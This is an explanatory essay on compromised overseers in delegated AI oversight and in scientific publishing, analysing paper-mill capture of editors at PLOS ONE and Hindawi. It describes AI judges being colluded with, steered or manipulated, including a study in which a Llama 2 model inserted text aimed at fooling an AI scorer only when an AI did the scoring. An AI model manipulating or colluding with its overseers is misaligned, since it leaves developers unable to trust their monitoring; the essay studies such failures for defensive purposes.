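# Compromised Intermediate Overseers in Delegated AI Oversight

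## Delegated oversight and how an overseer is compromised

Delegated oversight is the practice of appointing someone else to check work that one cannot fully check oneself. A publisher appoints journal editors, a regulator relies on auditors, and a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) pays people to grade its models' answers or uses one model to monitor another. The principal is the person or organisation for whom the work is checked. An intermediate overseer is a person or model that checks others' work for the principal and whose verdict the principal normally accepts. Often several overseers stand in sequence between the principal and the work, forming a delegation chain.

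The principal saves effort by not repeating the overseer's check, so whoever controls the overseer's verdict also controls what the principal believes about the work. An overseer is compromised when its verdicts no longer serve the principal, whatever the cause. If it has come to serve the party it is meant to check, this is usually called capture. Scientific publishing was recently harmed this way by paper mills, businesses that sell mass-produced or fabricated research papers, which got papers published by working through journal editors. AI developers now also delegate oversight, and some of their overseers are AI systems.

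### Why principals delegate checking

Principals delegate oversight mostly because their attention is limited. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) borrows from organisation theory the idea of a span of control, the number of workers one manager can manage effectively. For AI, this is the number of agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser) that a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. The paper gives no single number because the span depends on the field, the goal, and how much the principal will pay for reliability. Critical tasks may justify close and expensive oversight, while routine ones get less.

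How far a principal must trust a worker also depends on the kind of work. A computer can verify a formal mathematical proof, so the principal need not trust whoever wrote it. Open-ended research has no such test, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that the principal must then either trust the worker or arrange a labour-intensive review. Judging whether a chatbot's answer is good, or whether an agent's odd behaviour is sinister, looks much more like research than proof-checking.

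Someone who acts on another's behalf may have different aims and may withhold information. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. Appointing an overseer to manage the problem among workers recreates it one level up, because the overseer also acts on someone else's behalf. The traditional remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that these will work well on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Speed alone pushes developers towards AI overseers, because models produce text faster than any human can read it.

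### Two delegation chains in AI development

One chain, called the rating chain here, starts with a developer who wants a model to give good answers but cannot write down a formula for "good".

1. The developer hires a contractor, which recruits raters, people who score or compare AI outputs for pay.
2. A rater reads a prompt with two candidate answers and marks the better one.
3. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, a model that predicts human ratings.
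4. The final model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

In its standard form, the reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores 2 points higher, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The trained model then scores answers that no rater has read.

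The developer is far removed from individual verdicts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an episode in which Anthropic's contractors accounted for 133 million chats, more than any in-house team would read one by one.

The other chain, the monitoring chain, runs while agents work. An AI judge is a language model that scores, approves or monitors another model's output. In this chain, it reads what an agent is doing and raises an alarm if something looks wrong, and a human then decides what to do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a short version in which a classifier watches for models that probe or try to escape a testing environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

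OpenAI describes a longer chain in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). It begins with activation probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal activity, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), such monitoring extends beyond the company's internal use to all tool-using work in the external deployment of GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI released in September 2026.

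Very little of this reaches a person. ai.rud.is (2026), a site that examined Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, puts manual review at about 50 trajectories (records of an agent's steps through a task) a week. A further automated stage removes false alarms before humans see anything, and the monitors do not cover all agent use. Even excellent reviewers see only what the layers below send up, so a week without alarms could mean that the agents behaved well or that the judge has stopped detecting misbehavior.

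### Five routes to compromise

An overseer can fail through bribery or shared interest, impersonation, negligence, manipulation by the material it is checking, or a weakness it shares with the system it oversees. Only bribery and impersonation necessarily involve someone who intends the betrayal. The threat of dismissal or prosecution can deter such people, but it does not help an overseer detect errors it is unable to recognize.

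Bribery is a familiar way to compromise an overseer, as when a paper mill pays an editor to accept its manuscripts. Shared interest can have the same effect without payment and perhaps without a conscious decision, as when an auditor who depends on a factory for next year's contract finds reasons to be lenient. Intent is even harder to identify between AI systems. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, partly because simpler systems may have nothing that amounts to an intention to collude. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (2025) distinguishes explicit collusion, in which agents exchange strategic information, from implicit collusion, in which they arrive at cooperative strategies independently.

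Implicit collusion probably already happens in commerce. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite research finding that margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, which they take as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude. Petrol pricing is quite different from oversight, but if a judge and a worker both did better when the judge was lenient, it would be unwise to trust the judge just because the two had not conspired.

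In impersonation, an attacker gets a job as a rater under false pretenses. No one else has to intend harm for this to work, as long as vetting is lax. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has conceded in a footnote that a threat actor could probably have found work at one of its vendors before April 2026.

Negligence, such as a tired reviewer clicking "approve" without reading, is much better measured. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue". Users approve 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone is weak evidence of negligence, because most of the commands are probably harmless and deserve approval.

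In test results that hyrax.dev reports, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an AI classifier stopped 937 (89%). The humans' rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. Anthropic was making the case for its own classifier when it released its data, so some caution is in order, but the gap is very wide. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they still read plans but have stopped reading prompts.

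An overseer with sound motives can still be manipulated by the material it checks. For example, a document under review may contain text that sways the AI judge reading it. One would usually suspect the document's author of planting the text, but manipulation can also arise without intent. If training rewards whatever the judge scores highly, a model can drift towards outputs that exploit the judge's quirks. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion between models in simulated markets, sensibly concludes that oversight "must assume incentives to evade, not intent".

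The last way an overseer can be compromised is through a shared weakness, which nobody intends. For example, an AI judge may overlook a programming error because it is built on the same model as the agent that made the error. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that supervising models rest on the same kind of internal representations as the agents they supervise and can inherit their biases. Overseers then make correlated errors, meaning that several of them fail on the same items more often than expected by chance. Adding another judge built on the same model therefore helps much less than it appears to.

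### How much a compromised overseer lets through

Suppose that B bad items arrive for checking. A share s of them reaches compromised overseers, who pass every one. The remaining share, 1 − s, goes to honest overseers, who miss a share m. The number passed is

B(s + (1 − s)m).

Suppose B = 1,000, m = 5%, and one overseer in a pool of 400 (0.25%) is compromised. If the principal assigns work at random and in equal amounts, s is also 0.25% on average. About 52 bad items pass, compared with 50 if no overseer were compromised, so honest mistakes account for nearly all of them.

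Producers of bad work might practise steering, which means getting their work sent to an overseer they choose. If they steer half of the bad items to the one compromised overseer, 500 pass there and another 25 get past the honest overseers, for a total of 525. Only the routing has changed, since the pool is exactly as honest as before.

Subtracting the honest misses, Bm, from the total leaves Bs(1 − m), the extra misses caused by compromise. This number grows in proportion to s and shrinks as honest overseers miss more. The table compares the example's 5% miss rate with the rates implied by the figures in hyrax.dev, again for 1,000 bad items.

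| Share that honest overseers miss | Nobody compromised | 0.25% compromised, random assignment | Half of bad items steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (example) | 50 | 52 | 525 |
| 11% (AI classifier) | 110 | 112 | 555 |
| 86.4% (human testers) | 864 | 864 | 932 |

The human testers miss so much that bribing one would gain an attacker almost nothing. Compromise does the most harm where honest overseers are good at catching problems. If a principal makes honest overseers more diligent but doesn't change how work is routed, a compromised overseer therefore becomes more valuable to whoever controls it.

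For simplicity, the formula holds B fixed, although producers who discover a reliable route will presumably send more through it. It also assumes a pool with many members. If a developer uses one AI judge for everything, random assignment has no effect. If a certain kind of bad item fools that judge every time, s is effectively 1 for that kind and all 1,000 pass.

In the rating chain, compromised raters do harm by shifting the reward model's scores rather than by admitting or rejecting anything. Suppose honest raters prefer the better of two answers 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20. If 0.25% of the comparisons go to compromised raters who always choose the worse answer, the gap falls only to 2.17. If half of the comparisons are steered to them, the better answer wins only 45% of the time and the gap becomes −0.20. The reward model then scores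 the worse answer higher, and the final model is trained on those scores.

### Overseers as targets in research on multi-agent risk

Research on multi-agent AI systems has begun to treat the overseer as a possible target of attack. Hammond and colleagues regard any agent acting for a principal as an extension of that principal that others can attack, and they include overseer agents among the targets. They argue more broadly that safety schemes in which one model checks another depend on the models having different objectives, so collusion immediately undermines such schemes. They add that agents that share a training process may collude or fail together.

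They also record Eric Drexler's dissenting view that collusion should be straightforward to prevent by restricting the models' communication channels, training data and objectives. They reply that very few researchers have examined how well the schemes withstand collusion. That is fair, but the lack of research also weakens the case for confident pessimism.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small version of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, on 120 synthetic documents that mentioned ways of manipulating language models. They then asked it for film reviews that would earn the highest possible score, without telling it to cheat. When its instructions indicated that another language model would do the scoring, 4% of its attempts contained text aimed at manipulating the scorer, which returned 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10. This never happened when the instructions indicated a human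 scorer. Both models are old and weak by current standards, and the training documents supplied the idea, so the 4% rate can't be used to estimate how often today's agents would do this. The experiment does show that a model can learn such behaviour from reading about it and then use it selectively on AI overseers.

Human overseers can also be targets. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) include both the deception of a human operator and a tampered software update in the same threat model, and ask whether operators have the time and the mandate to review what agents produce. They argue that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. They say they are anticipating threats that are not yet widely observed.

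If that is right, vetting each agent separately will not protect the overseer, and *Institutional AI* makes the same point about attacks on oversight. In its market simulations, instructing the agents not to collude did not reliably stop them when collusion was profitable. Bisconti and colleagues instead propose varying the kinds of oversight signal, duplicating the paths of observation and separating the authority of different supervisors. Their proposal is conceptual, and they leave the experiments to future work.

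## The PLOS ONE editors linked to 30% of the journal's retractions

Scientific publishing offers an unusually clear record of overseers who failed, because some journals, including PLOS ONE, print the name of the editor who accepted each paper. PLOS ONE is a "mega-journal" run by the nonprofit Public Library of Science (PLOS). It publishes very large numbers of papers across many disciplines and relies on thousands of outside volunteers to decide which ones to accept. In 2025, researchers at Northwestern University and elsewhere used the editors' names to find out whether the same editors had accepted the journal's problematic papers.

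### What paper mills sell and why they need editors

A paper mill's customers are researchers who need publications to advance their careers. They can buy a finished manuscript, often with invented data, or just a place in the list of authors. In August 2026 a computer scientist received an unprompted email offering coauthorship of articles bound for prestigious journals. The sender called itself Springer Journals Online and is not the publisher Springer, as Retraction Watch's *A company named Springer that isn’t the publisher is offering authorship* (2026) reports. (Retraction Watch is a news site that tracks retractions, the formal withdrawals of published papers.)

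Demand seems high in some places. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong et al., 2025) cites a survey of medical residents in southwest China in which 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, having others write them, or writing them for others. Some publishers estimate that up to one in seven of their submissions probably comes from a paper mill.

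A fabricated manuscript is worth little to the customer until a journal publishes it, so a paper mill that can promise acceptance is selling something much more valuable. Some brokers sell only acceptance. One of them, ARDA, charges $250 to $500 and has customers supply their own manuscripts, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Footprints of a fraudulent system*.

The handling editor picks a paper's reviewers and decides whether to accept it, so a paper mill can secure an acceptance by bribing that editor. A mill could instead bribe a reviewer, but it would have to know who was going to review the paper, and the editor could still overrule that reviewer. A compromised editor can choose friendly reviewers, cite their reports as grounds for acceptance, and do the same for later manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch, PLOS ONE's handling editors come from outside the journal's staff and run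 peer review with only as much staff input as they request. Pesquisa FAPESP reports that the journal has 22 paid editorial staff.

Paper mills can compensate editors with authorship instead of cash. *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021) examined a Russia-based company that advertised authorship slots on its website. Some advertisements listed one slot as reserved for an editor of the journal. The study traced 21 of the company's papers to MDPI journals, and 20 of those papers had coauthors connected with the same Eastern European country. Several of these coauthors edited MDPI journals or special issues. According to the study, these editors probably did not buy their slots like ordinary customers. An editor compensated this way gains a publication that looks normal on a CV.

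Richardson and colleagues found a further hint that mills have help inside journals. They assembled 2,213 articles that PubPeer users had linked to one another through duplicated images. (PubPeer is a website where readers comment on published papers, mostly to report problems.) Articles that shared images tended to appear at about the same time and with the same publisher. This pattern fits mills sending batches of papers to journals where someone could guarantee acceptance. The articles would probably be more scattered if mills had submitted them one by one and hoped for a lapse, although a mill might keep returning to a journal with lax standards.

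### Testing each editor's record

The main analysis covers 276,956 articles that PLOS ONE had published since 2006 and the 18,329 editors who accepted them. By early 2024, the journal had retracted 702 of the articles, and 2,241 had received PubPeer comments. For each year of publication, Richardson and colleagues counted how many articles each editor had accepted and how many of those were later retracted.

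Comparing raw retraction counts would be unfair to editors who accept many articles. One editor in the study had accepted 852, and anyone with that many will probably see a few retractions. Retraction rates also vary between years. The researchers therefore used a Poisson binomial test, which gives the probability that an editor would have so many retractions if retractions were randomly distributed among each year's articles.

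In symbols, suppose an editor accepted n articles. Let p_i be the share of all the journal's articles from article i's year that ended in retraction. If only chance is at work, article i has probability p_i of retraction, independently of the others. The editor's expected number of retractions is then p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n, and the probability of exactly k retractions is

P(K = k) = Σ_A [ ∏_(i in A) p_i × ∏_(j not in A) (1 − p_j) ],

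where the sum runs over every set A of k articles that one could pick from the n. Adding up these probabilities for the editor's actual count and all higher counts gives the p-value.

A hypothetical editor who accepted 40 articles in a year with a 0.1% retraction rate and 20 in a year with a 1% rate would have an expected 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24 retractions. The chance of three or more is only about 0.0018. But the journal has 18,329 editors, and if all of them had this workload, about 32 would have three or more retractions by chance.

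The researchers handled this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It ranks all m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than (k/m) × 0.05, and flags everyone up to that rank. On average, no more than about 5% of the people flagged should be flukes. With 18,329 tests and 22 people flagged, the cutoff is about 0.00006, and the invented editor would need five retractions to meet it.

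The researchers ran the test on retractions, PubPeer comments and quick acceptance, meaning acceptance within 30 days of submission. They then ran a similar test to find authors whose accepted papers had gone to flagged editors more often than chance would explain.

| Marker | Editors flagged | Authors whose papers went unusually often to those editors |
|---|---|---|
| Later retraction | 22 | 21 |
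| PubPeer comments | 33 | 18 |
| Acceptance within 30 days | 88 | 7 |

The author counts are probably far too low, since the researchers could reliably identify only 8.8% of PLOS ONE's authors. Quick acceptance flagged the most editors and the fewest authors, and the researchers consider it a weaker sign of collusion at this journal. One of them, a former PLOS ONE editor, recalls that the journal used to encourage its editors to work fast.

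The findings held up when the researchers tightened the threshold. The conclusions also stayed the same within cell biology, the only field with enough retractions to check whether flagged editors simply worked in fields with many retractions. The same method flagged 53 editors for retractions across ten journals of another publisher, Hindawi. It also flagged 84 conferences of the engineering society IEEE, treating each conference as a single editor.

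### What the retraction rates imply

The best-known result is that 45 PLOS ONE editors, 0.25% of the total, handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. The researchers flagged most of these editors based on retractions of, or comments on, papers they had accepted. The group also includes editors whose own submissions went unusually often to other flagged editors.

Those percentages are enough to work out how often each group's articles ended in retraction:

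- The 45 editors accepted about 0.013 × 276,956 ≈ 3,600 articles, of which about 0.302 × 702 ≈ 212 ended in retraction. That is a rate of about 5.9%.
- Everyone else accepted about 273,400 articles, of which about 490 ended in retraction. That is about 0.18%.

An article accepted by one of the 45 editors was therefore about 33 times as likely to be retracted as one accepted by an editor outside the group. At the other editors' rate, the group would have had six or seven retractions.

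About 94% of the articles these editors accepted had not been retracted by early 2024, though some of those may be bad papers that nobody has examined yet. Removing all 45 editors would not have solved the journal's problem, because other editors accepted 70% of the retracted articles. The test can find an editor who accepts a long run of bad papers, but not one who accepts a single bad paper as a favour to a friend.

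It is also tempting to conclude that producers of bad papers steered 30% of their work to these 45 people. The formula from the previous section shows why that would be a mistake. With s as the share of bad submissions that reaches compromised editors and m as the honest editors' miss rate, the compromised editors' share of all the bad papers accepted is

s / (s + (1 − s)m).

Setting this to 30.2% gives s ≈ 18% if honest editors miss half of the bad papers, but only about 2% if they miss 5%. The more careful the honest editors are, the less steering it takes to reach 30%. (This treats retracted papers as a fair sample of the bad ones, which they may not be.)

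### Editors who handled one another's papers

To see how the flagged people were connected, Richardson and colleagues drew a network with an arrow from each author to the editor who had accepted that author's paper. The members of one dense cluster worked in four countries, served as editors between 2020 and 2023, and sent most of their own submissions to each other. The cluster had 19 members, according to a *Nature* news report quoted in Freethought Blogs' *Bad apples identified*. PLOS ONE has retracted more than half of the articles these editors accepted, with nearly identical notices citing concerns about authorship, competing interests and peer review.

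The wording of those notices comes from an investigation that PLOS began in March 2022. An editor handling agriculture manuscripts noticed that one author had submitted at least 40 papers in ten months, and told the journal's ethics team. The team looked at who had written and handled the papers and kept finding the same names. Within a month, its list had grown from 50 papers to more than 300 submissions, about 100 of them already published. Retraction Watch reported these figures that August, when the first 20 retractions came out.

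The submissions listed more than 1,700 authors. About three-quarters appeared only once, and PLOS thought they were probably not to blame. Forty-one authors and editors had each been involved in ten or more submissions. PLOS's ethics team, led by Renee Hoch, found that authors and editors had failed to disclose recent collaborations or shared employers, and that editors had invited reviewers with undisclosed ties to the authors. The papers contained none of the duplicated images or plagiarized text that usually reveal a paper mill. Hoch suspected that a group was selling help with getting papers through review, but PLOS did not establish exactly what had happened.

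About 75% of the editors involved had joined the board since 2020, the year the suspicious submissions began, and had published with each other. So the network may have grown more by getting its own members appointed than by corrupting established editors. PLOS ONE needs thousands of volunteers, which must make it hard to vet each one closely. The risk is similar to that of people impersonating AI raters, except that these editors could join under their own names.

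Board membership was useful because papers did not go to editors at random. Richardson and colleagues call assignment at PLOS ONE "supposedly random", but authors can recommend an editor. The journal has trouble finding editors for most papers, so it has good reason to accept when an author suggests someone willing. In the 2022 case, authors had requested the same editor for a quarter of the submissions, about 75, and that editor handled more than 30.

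The three authors who answered Retraction Watch's questions all rejected the retractions. One said that the authors had proposed two other editors and that PLOS staff had chosen the one who handled the paper. If so, authors' requests for particular editors do not fully explain how manuscripts reached the network's editors.

*Nature*'s reporters also identified five editors who had handled about 15% of all PLOS ONE's retracted papers by July 2025. The most prominent, a member of the cluster, edited 79 articles between 2019 and 2023, and the journal later retracted 52 of them. At the journal's average rate in Richardson and colleagues' data, one would expect 0.2 retractions. This editor had also coauthored seven papers that PLOS ONE retracted with the same notice.

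According to Pesquisa FAPESP, the editor replied that the decisions rested on reviewers' reports and that editors lacked the tools to detect conflicts of interest. PLOS ONE removed the editor from its board in 2022. The editor has since stopped editing for any publisher, complaining that publishers act as if they were innocent once someone questions a published paper. That complaint is partly fair, since PLOS designed the system in which authors could ask for their editor and volunteers worked with little supervision.

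PLOS also had earlier warnings. *Megajournal mismanagement* examined the records of nearly 7,000 PLOS ONE editors from 2006 to 2015, measuring, among other things, how active each editor was and how quickly they accepted papers. Grove's *Megajournal editors ‘swapped acceptances for citations’* reports that Petersen, who carried out the study, urged mega-journals to limit how many articles one editor could handle. PLOS replied that it had already removed some editors who fell below its standards. A limit would have reduced how many papers any one captured editor could let through, but it would have been less effective against a group of 19, who could divide the papers among themselves.

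### How far the statistics support collusion

The way the researchers chose the 45 editors inflates the 30.2% figure. They picked many of these editors because of their retractions, then reported the group's share of retractions. If 702 retractions fell at random on 18,329 editors with equal workloads, the 45 editors with the most would still have about 8% of them. But selection can't explain the whole effect, because 30.2% is much higher than 8%, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would flag hardly anyone if luck were the only cause.

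A better test would flag editors on their record up to some date and then count only later retractions. *Nature*'s figures come fairly close to this for one of the five editors it covered, who handled 54 articles between 2017 and 2021. PLOS ONE had retracted 12 of them by the end of 2024 and retracted another 31 in 2025, well after Richardson and colleagues had collected their data. This is only one editor, and the reporters chose the five because they had so many retractions.

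A harder problem is that PLOS's 2022 investigation selected papers largely by who had written and handled them. "We're not talking about the content of the articles at all," Hoch told Retraction Watch. The editor's identity helped bring about these retractions, so the test's finding that retractions cluster around certain editors partly reflects how PLOS selected the papers. The test also assumes that articles are retracted independently of each other, but a single inquiry could add many retractions to one editor's record at once. The p-values therefore overstate how unlikely these records were.

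Retraction counts also depend on how hard people look for problems. PLOS ONE retracted 53 papers in 2018, according to Retraction Watch's *How one journal became a "major retraction engine"* (2019), at about the time it was expanding its ethics team and working through hundreds of outside reports of duplicated images. An editor could look worse than an equally careless colleague only because a diligent image checker had examined papers in the editor's field.

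The PubPeer results partly guard against this problem because the comments come from readers, not PLOS. The comments flagged more editors than the retractions did. But they are not fully independent, since many precede a retraction and may prompt it, and readers who find one bad paper may well look for others from the same source.

A flagged editor whose record is too bad to be explained by chance might still have been careless or deceived. A volunteer who trusted friendly reviewers, without knowing that they had worked with the authors, could have much the same record as one who took bribes. The most prominent editor offers essentially this defence.

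In *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise*, a blog post that gives only Richardson's own views, Richardson (2025) says outright that editors abuse their positions to collude with authors. The journal article is more cautious, saying that the researchers cannot tell where commercial mills were involved and where the flagged editors were part of informal networks of colleagues. Richardson also told the journal *Science* that some editors might be taking bribes and others might have informal arrangements with colleagues.

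Collusion is the most likely explanation for the cluster. Its members sent their papers to one another, many had published together without disclosing it, and 25 of the 45 flagged editors had written papers that PLOS ONE retracted. Outsiders deceiving the editors would not easily produce that combination. The evidence against flagged editors outside the cluster is weaker, and for some of them it is little more than the number of bad papers they handled.

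A publisher can stop sending papers to an editor with a terrible record without first determining whether the editor is corrupt or gullible. It needs much less proof to do this than to accuse the editor publicly.

### Looking for ties before publication

Testing editors by their results is slow because someone has to discover the bad papers first. Only 28.7% of the suspected mill papers that Richardson and colleagues could trace had been retracted. An editor's past collaborations, by contrast, are on record before the editor accepts any papers.

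EditorCheck, a tool that J. Di Scala and colleagues presented at a digital libraries conference on October 15, 2026, uses this by searching publication metadata for earlier collaborations between a paper's handling editor and its authors. The researchers compared the results with the publishers' conflict-of-interest rules. More than 10,000 papers from PLOS and MDPI broke those rules, according to Retraction Watch's *Thousands of research studies violate journal policies on collaborations* (2026). ScienceWatchdog.id's *Ribuan Artikel Ilmiah Memiliki Potensi Konflik Kepentingan antara Editor dan Penulis* (2026) gives the count as 10,695 out of more than 500,000, or about 2%, and describes the conflicts as potential.

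That caution is sensible. The 2% is about eight times PLOS ONE's overall retraction rate, so most papers with such a tie have probably not been retracted, and in a small field the best-qualified editor may well have worked with the authors. The tool also cannot detect a bribe or a friendship that never led to a joint paper. A network that knew about the check could assign its papers to members who had not published together. In August 2022, Hoch declined to describe some of the changes PLOS was making in response to its investigation, for fear of helping people get around them.

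Conflict-of-interest rules alone seem to achieve little. *Current policies governing editorial conflicts of interest are ineffective* (2023) examined half a million papers from six publishers and found that editors accepted papers faster when they had ties to the authors. It concluded that policy changes at PLOS and the journal PNAS had limited effect.

Publishers have begun to automate enforcement. In March 2026, Elsevier extended a screening tool to nearly 2,000 journals. The tool checks for editorial conflicts of interest, among other problems (*Elsevier expands article submission screening tool to strengthen research credibility*, 2026). By September, one Elsevier journal, *Science of the Total Environment*, had retracted 165 papers that year, most of them for suspicious authorship changes or editors' conflicts of interest (Retraction Watch, *Elsevier journal retracts 100+ papers for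 authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest*, 2026).

Outsiders can run such checks only where a publisher reveals who handled each paper. In Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’* (2025), Hoch said that PLOS ONE became a test case partly because it names its editors and allows bulk downloads, and that other publishers have the same problems. Hindawi's articles were also available in bulk when Richardson and colleagues did their work, but its owner, Wiley, no longer offers the public bulk access.

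## Guest editors at Hindawi and the move to other journals

At PLOS ONE, an author who wanted a friendly editor still had to get the paper to that editor. Special issues make this much easier. A special issue is a collection of papers on one theme, and a journal often hands it to a guest editor, an outsider who has a handling editor's powers for that collection. Guest editors may also invite the authors, so a paper mill that controls a guest editor doesn't need to steer its papers to a friendly editor. Mills exploited this widely at Hindawi, a publisher of about 200 open-access journals, which are free to read and charge authors instead. Hindawi retracted more than 11,000 papers between November 2022 and March 2024.

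### How special issues became a business

Special issues date back to the 17th century, when the Royal Society published collections of its members' work soon after launching its first journal, according to *‘Special issue-ization’ as a growth and revenue strategy* (2024). Since 2000, newer publishers such as Hindawi, MDPI and Frontiers have used special issues mainly to grow. These publishers charge a fee for each paper they publish, so they earn money only from papers they accept. Guest editors find authors and reviewers for these publishers, and Undark's *In a Tipster’s Note, a View of Science Publishing’s Achilles Heel* (2023) notes that they typically do this unpaid.

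Crosetto, Gómez Barreiro and Hanson (2026), in *The Issue with Special Issues*, call the result the largest delegation of editorial power ever in academic publishing. They found more than 200,000 guest editors at five publishers, not including Hindawi. About 28,000 of these editors had run special issues in which guest editors wrote more than a third of the papers, which the researchers regard as misconduct, though not fraud. By that measure most guest editors behave responsibly, but no publisher can know so many people well.

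In the mid-2010s, Hindawi was already attracting authors with special issues and rapid publication, and was notorious for persistent emails inviting submissions, according to *Trouble at paper mill* from HEPI, a British higher education think tank. Its profit margin was 52% in 2019. Wiley, a much larger American publisher, bought it for $298 million in January 2021. Zhang (2023), in *Is Hindawi “well-positioned for revitalization?”*, shows that submissions then rose sharply at 24 Hindawi journals, all of which later had to retract papers. According to the blog Journal Metrics, 17% of Hindawi's papers came through special issues in 2019 and 53% in 2022.

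Wiley's chief executive later told investors that Hindawi had been on track to bring in $85 million, about half of it from special issues. Readers and universities treat publication as a sign that somebody has checked a paper, so the publisher is also an overseer. Its income comes from the authors whose papers it checks, much as some pollution auditors are paid by the factories they audit.

Guest editors had an incentive of their own. Hindawi gave each guest-editing team three fee waivers, which it could use for its own papers or to commission papers from others. Parashorea tomentella (2023), in *Hindawi Garbage Sorting System, Based on Citations*, suspects that this encouraged guest editors to look for further gains. (The name is a pseudonym that one of Hindawi's most persistent critics uses on PubPeer.)

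### One person behind several checks

Until October 2022, most of Hindawi's special issues began with a proposal from a researcher who volunteered to edit one. Staff checked the volunteer's expertise and identity, partly with outside software. After that, the process depended to some extent on trust that academics would behave ethically, as Hindawi conceded in a white paper of December 2023, which DXY's *Hindawi解决大规模出版操纵问题白皮书中译* (2023) reproduces in English and Chinese. The white paper also sets out how a mill takes over a special issue. Slightly condensed, the steps are:

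1. The mill invents or steals a researcher's identity, or pays a real researcher, and proposes a special issue. The topic is often very broad, so that almost any manuscript will fit.
2. It writes papers that look plausible to non-experts and plants irrelevant citations in them to raise particular researchers' citation counts.
3. It submits the papers under real or invented names. It may also sell places in the author lists, or take genuine papers from authors who will pay for a faster route.
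4. The guest editor sends the papers to reviewers whom the mill controls.
5. The guest editor accepts the papers, and the mill collects its money.

Each manuscript has formally passed several checks. Suppose that publication requires the approval of two reviewers and an editor, and that each would wrongly approve a bad paper 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a bad paper gets through with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%, and a third reviewer would lower this to 0.8%. But if a compromised guest editor picks the reviewers, that editor controls all the approvals, and the probability is close to 100% no matter how many reviewers are required.

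In the earlier formula, s is the share of bad work that reaches compromised overseers. When a mill writes papers for its own special issue, s is 1 from the start. Hindawi had some checks between acceptance and publication, but they evidently caught far too little.

### From one complaint to 11,371 retractions

In April 2022, the chief editor of a Hindawi journal raised concerns about papers in one special issue. Richard Bennett, a Hindawi vice president, told Retraction Watch that the company's research integrity team examined that issue and then the rest of the journal, and noticed some reviewers behaving oddly across many papers. He said new software let the team see reviewers' activity at all of Hindawi's journals at once, and the team found the same people at other journals. In September, Hindawi announced that it would retract 511 papers from 16 journals.

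Investigators had found reviews that shared duplicated text, reviewers who returned their reports extremely quickly, a few individuals who reviewed a great deal, and misuse of the databases publishers rely on to vet reviewers. A chief editor who sees only one journal's reports would struggle to spot most of this, because recognizing copied text requires seeing both copies. A high number of reviews is especially hard to treat as a warning sign because, according to the white paper, the services that recommend reviewers often rank people by how many reviews they have done. A fake reviewer therefore looks more reliable the more they review.

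Outsiders could not read the reviews, but they could analyze the published papers. Nick Wise, a researcher who investigates paper mills, checked the authors' contact addresses in a special issue with 62 papers. Only four matched the author's institution. Another 51 belonged to a single university where none of those authors worked, and many of the addresses were nearly sequential. Dorothy Bishop, a professor at Oxford, used the dates printed on each paper to calculate the time from submission to revised version. In one 2022 issue, the average was about 20 days. In that time, an editor should have found reviewers, waited for their reports and sent them to the authors for changes. The blogger jamesclaims, who describes both analyses in *The Hindawi Files. Part 2*, considers that turnaround impossible.

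Checking only for fast acceptance would have missed many of the bad papers, though. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Batch Retraction of Papers from Hindawi Journals*, found that the retracted papers had taken 46 days on average from submission to acceptance, well over the 30 days that counted as quick in the PLOS ONE study. Some of the text was a clearer warning sign than speed. In 967 of the papers, the authors stated that they had used no data, but many of those papers contained original data.

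Hindawi paused all special issues on October 14, 2022, and said it would reassess every manuscript awaiting publication. In March 2023, the Web of Science, a database that many universities use to decide which publications count, dropped 19 Hindawi journals. The next month Hindawi began retracting an estimated 1,200 more papers, and in May it closed four of the worst-affected journals.

A retraction normally follows an investigation of the paper, but investigating each one was hardly feasible here, so Hindawi hired contractors with PhDs. At least two people assessed each suspect paper, and a third assessed it if they disagreed. They looked for six indicators, including irrelevant citations, incoherent text and signs of manipulated review. Software combined the answers into a score, and Hindawi retracted any paper above a threshold. The clean-up, too, relied on delegated checkers, but this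 time Hindawi's own staff trained them, compared their answers and decided who checked what.

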